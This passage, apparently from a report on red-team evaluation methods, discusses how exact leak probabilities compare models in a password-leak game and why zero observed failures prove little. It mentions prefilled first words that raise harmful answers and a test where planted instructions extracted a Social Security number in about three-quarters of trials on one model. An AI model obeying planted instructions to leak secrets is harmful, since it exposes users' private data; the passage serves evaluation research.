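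Exact probabilities can distinguish two models even when neither has an observed failure. In the hardened password game, the full-text search described earlier found no leaks from the 4-billion-parameter model after either training method. The researchers could still compare the forecasts because they calculated the leak probabilities directly. The squared error was 0.560 after direct risk minimisation and 0.113 after forecast training. Such differences matter for studying forecasts, but they matter little for safety if both leak probabilities are already far too small for any attacker to exploit.

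Zero failures may also mean that the tester looked in the wrong place. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more data can close from gaps that it can't. Sampling more answers to the same prompts tightens the limit for those prompts only. Zhou and Wang found prompts for which the model's most likely first word led to no harmful answers in 100 samples, while another plausible first word led to harmful answers at least half the time. In the Social Security number test, direct requests never revealed the number on either model, but the attacker using planted instructions recovered all of it in about three-quarters of trials on Claude Opus 4.6.
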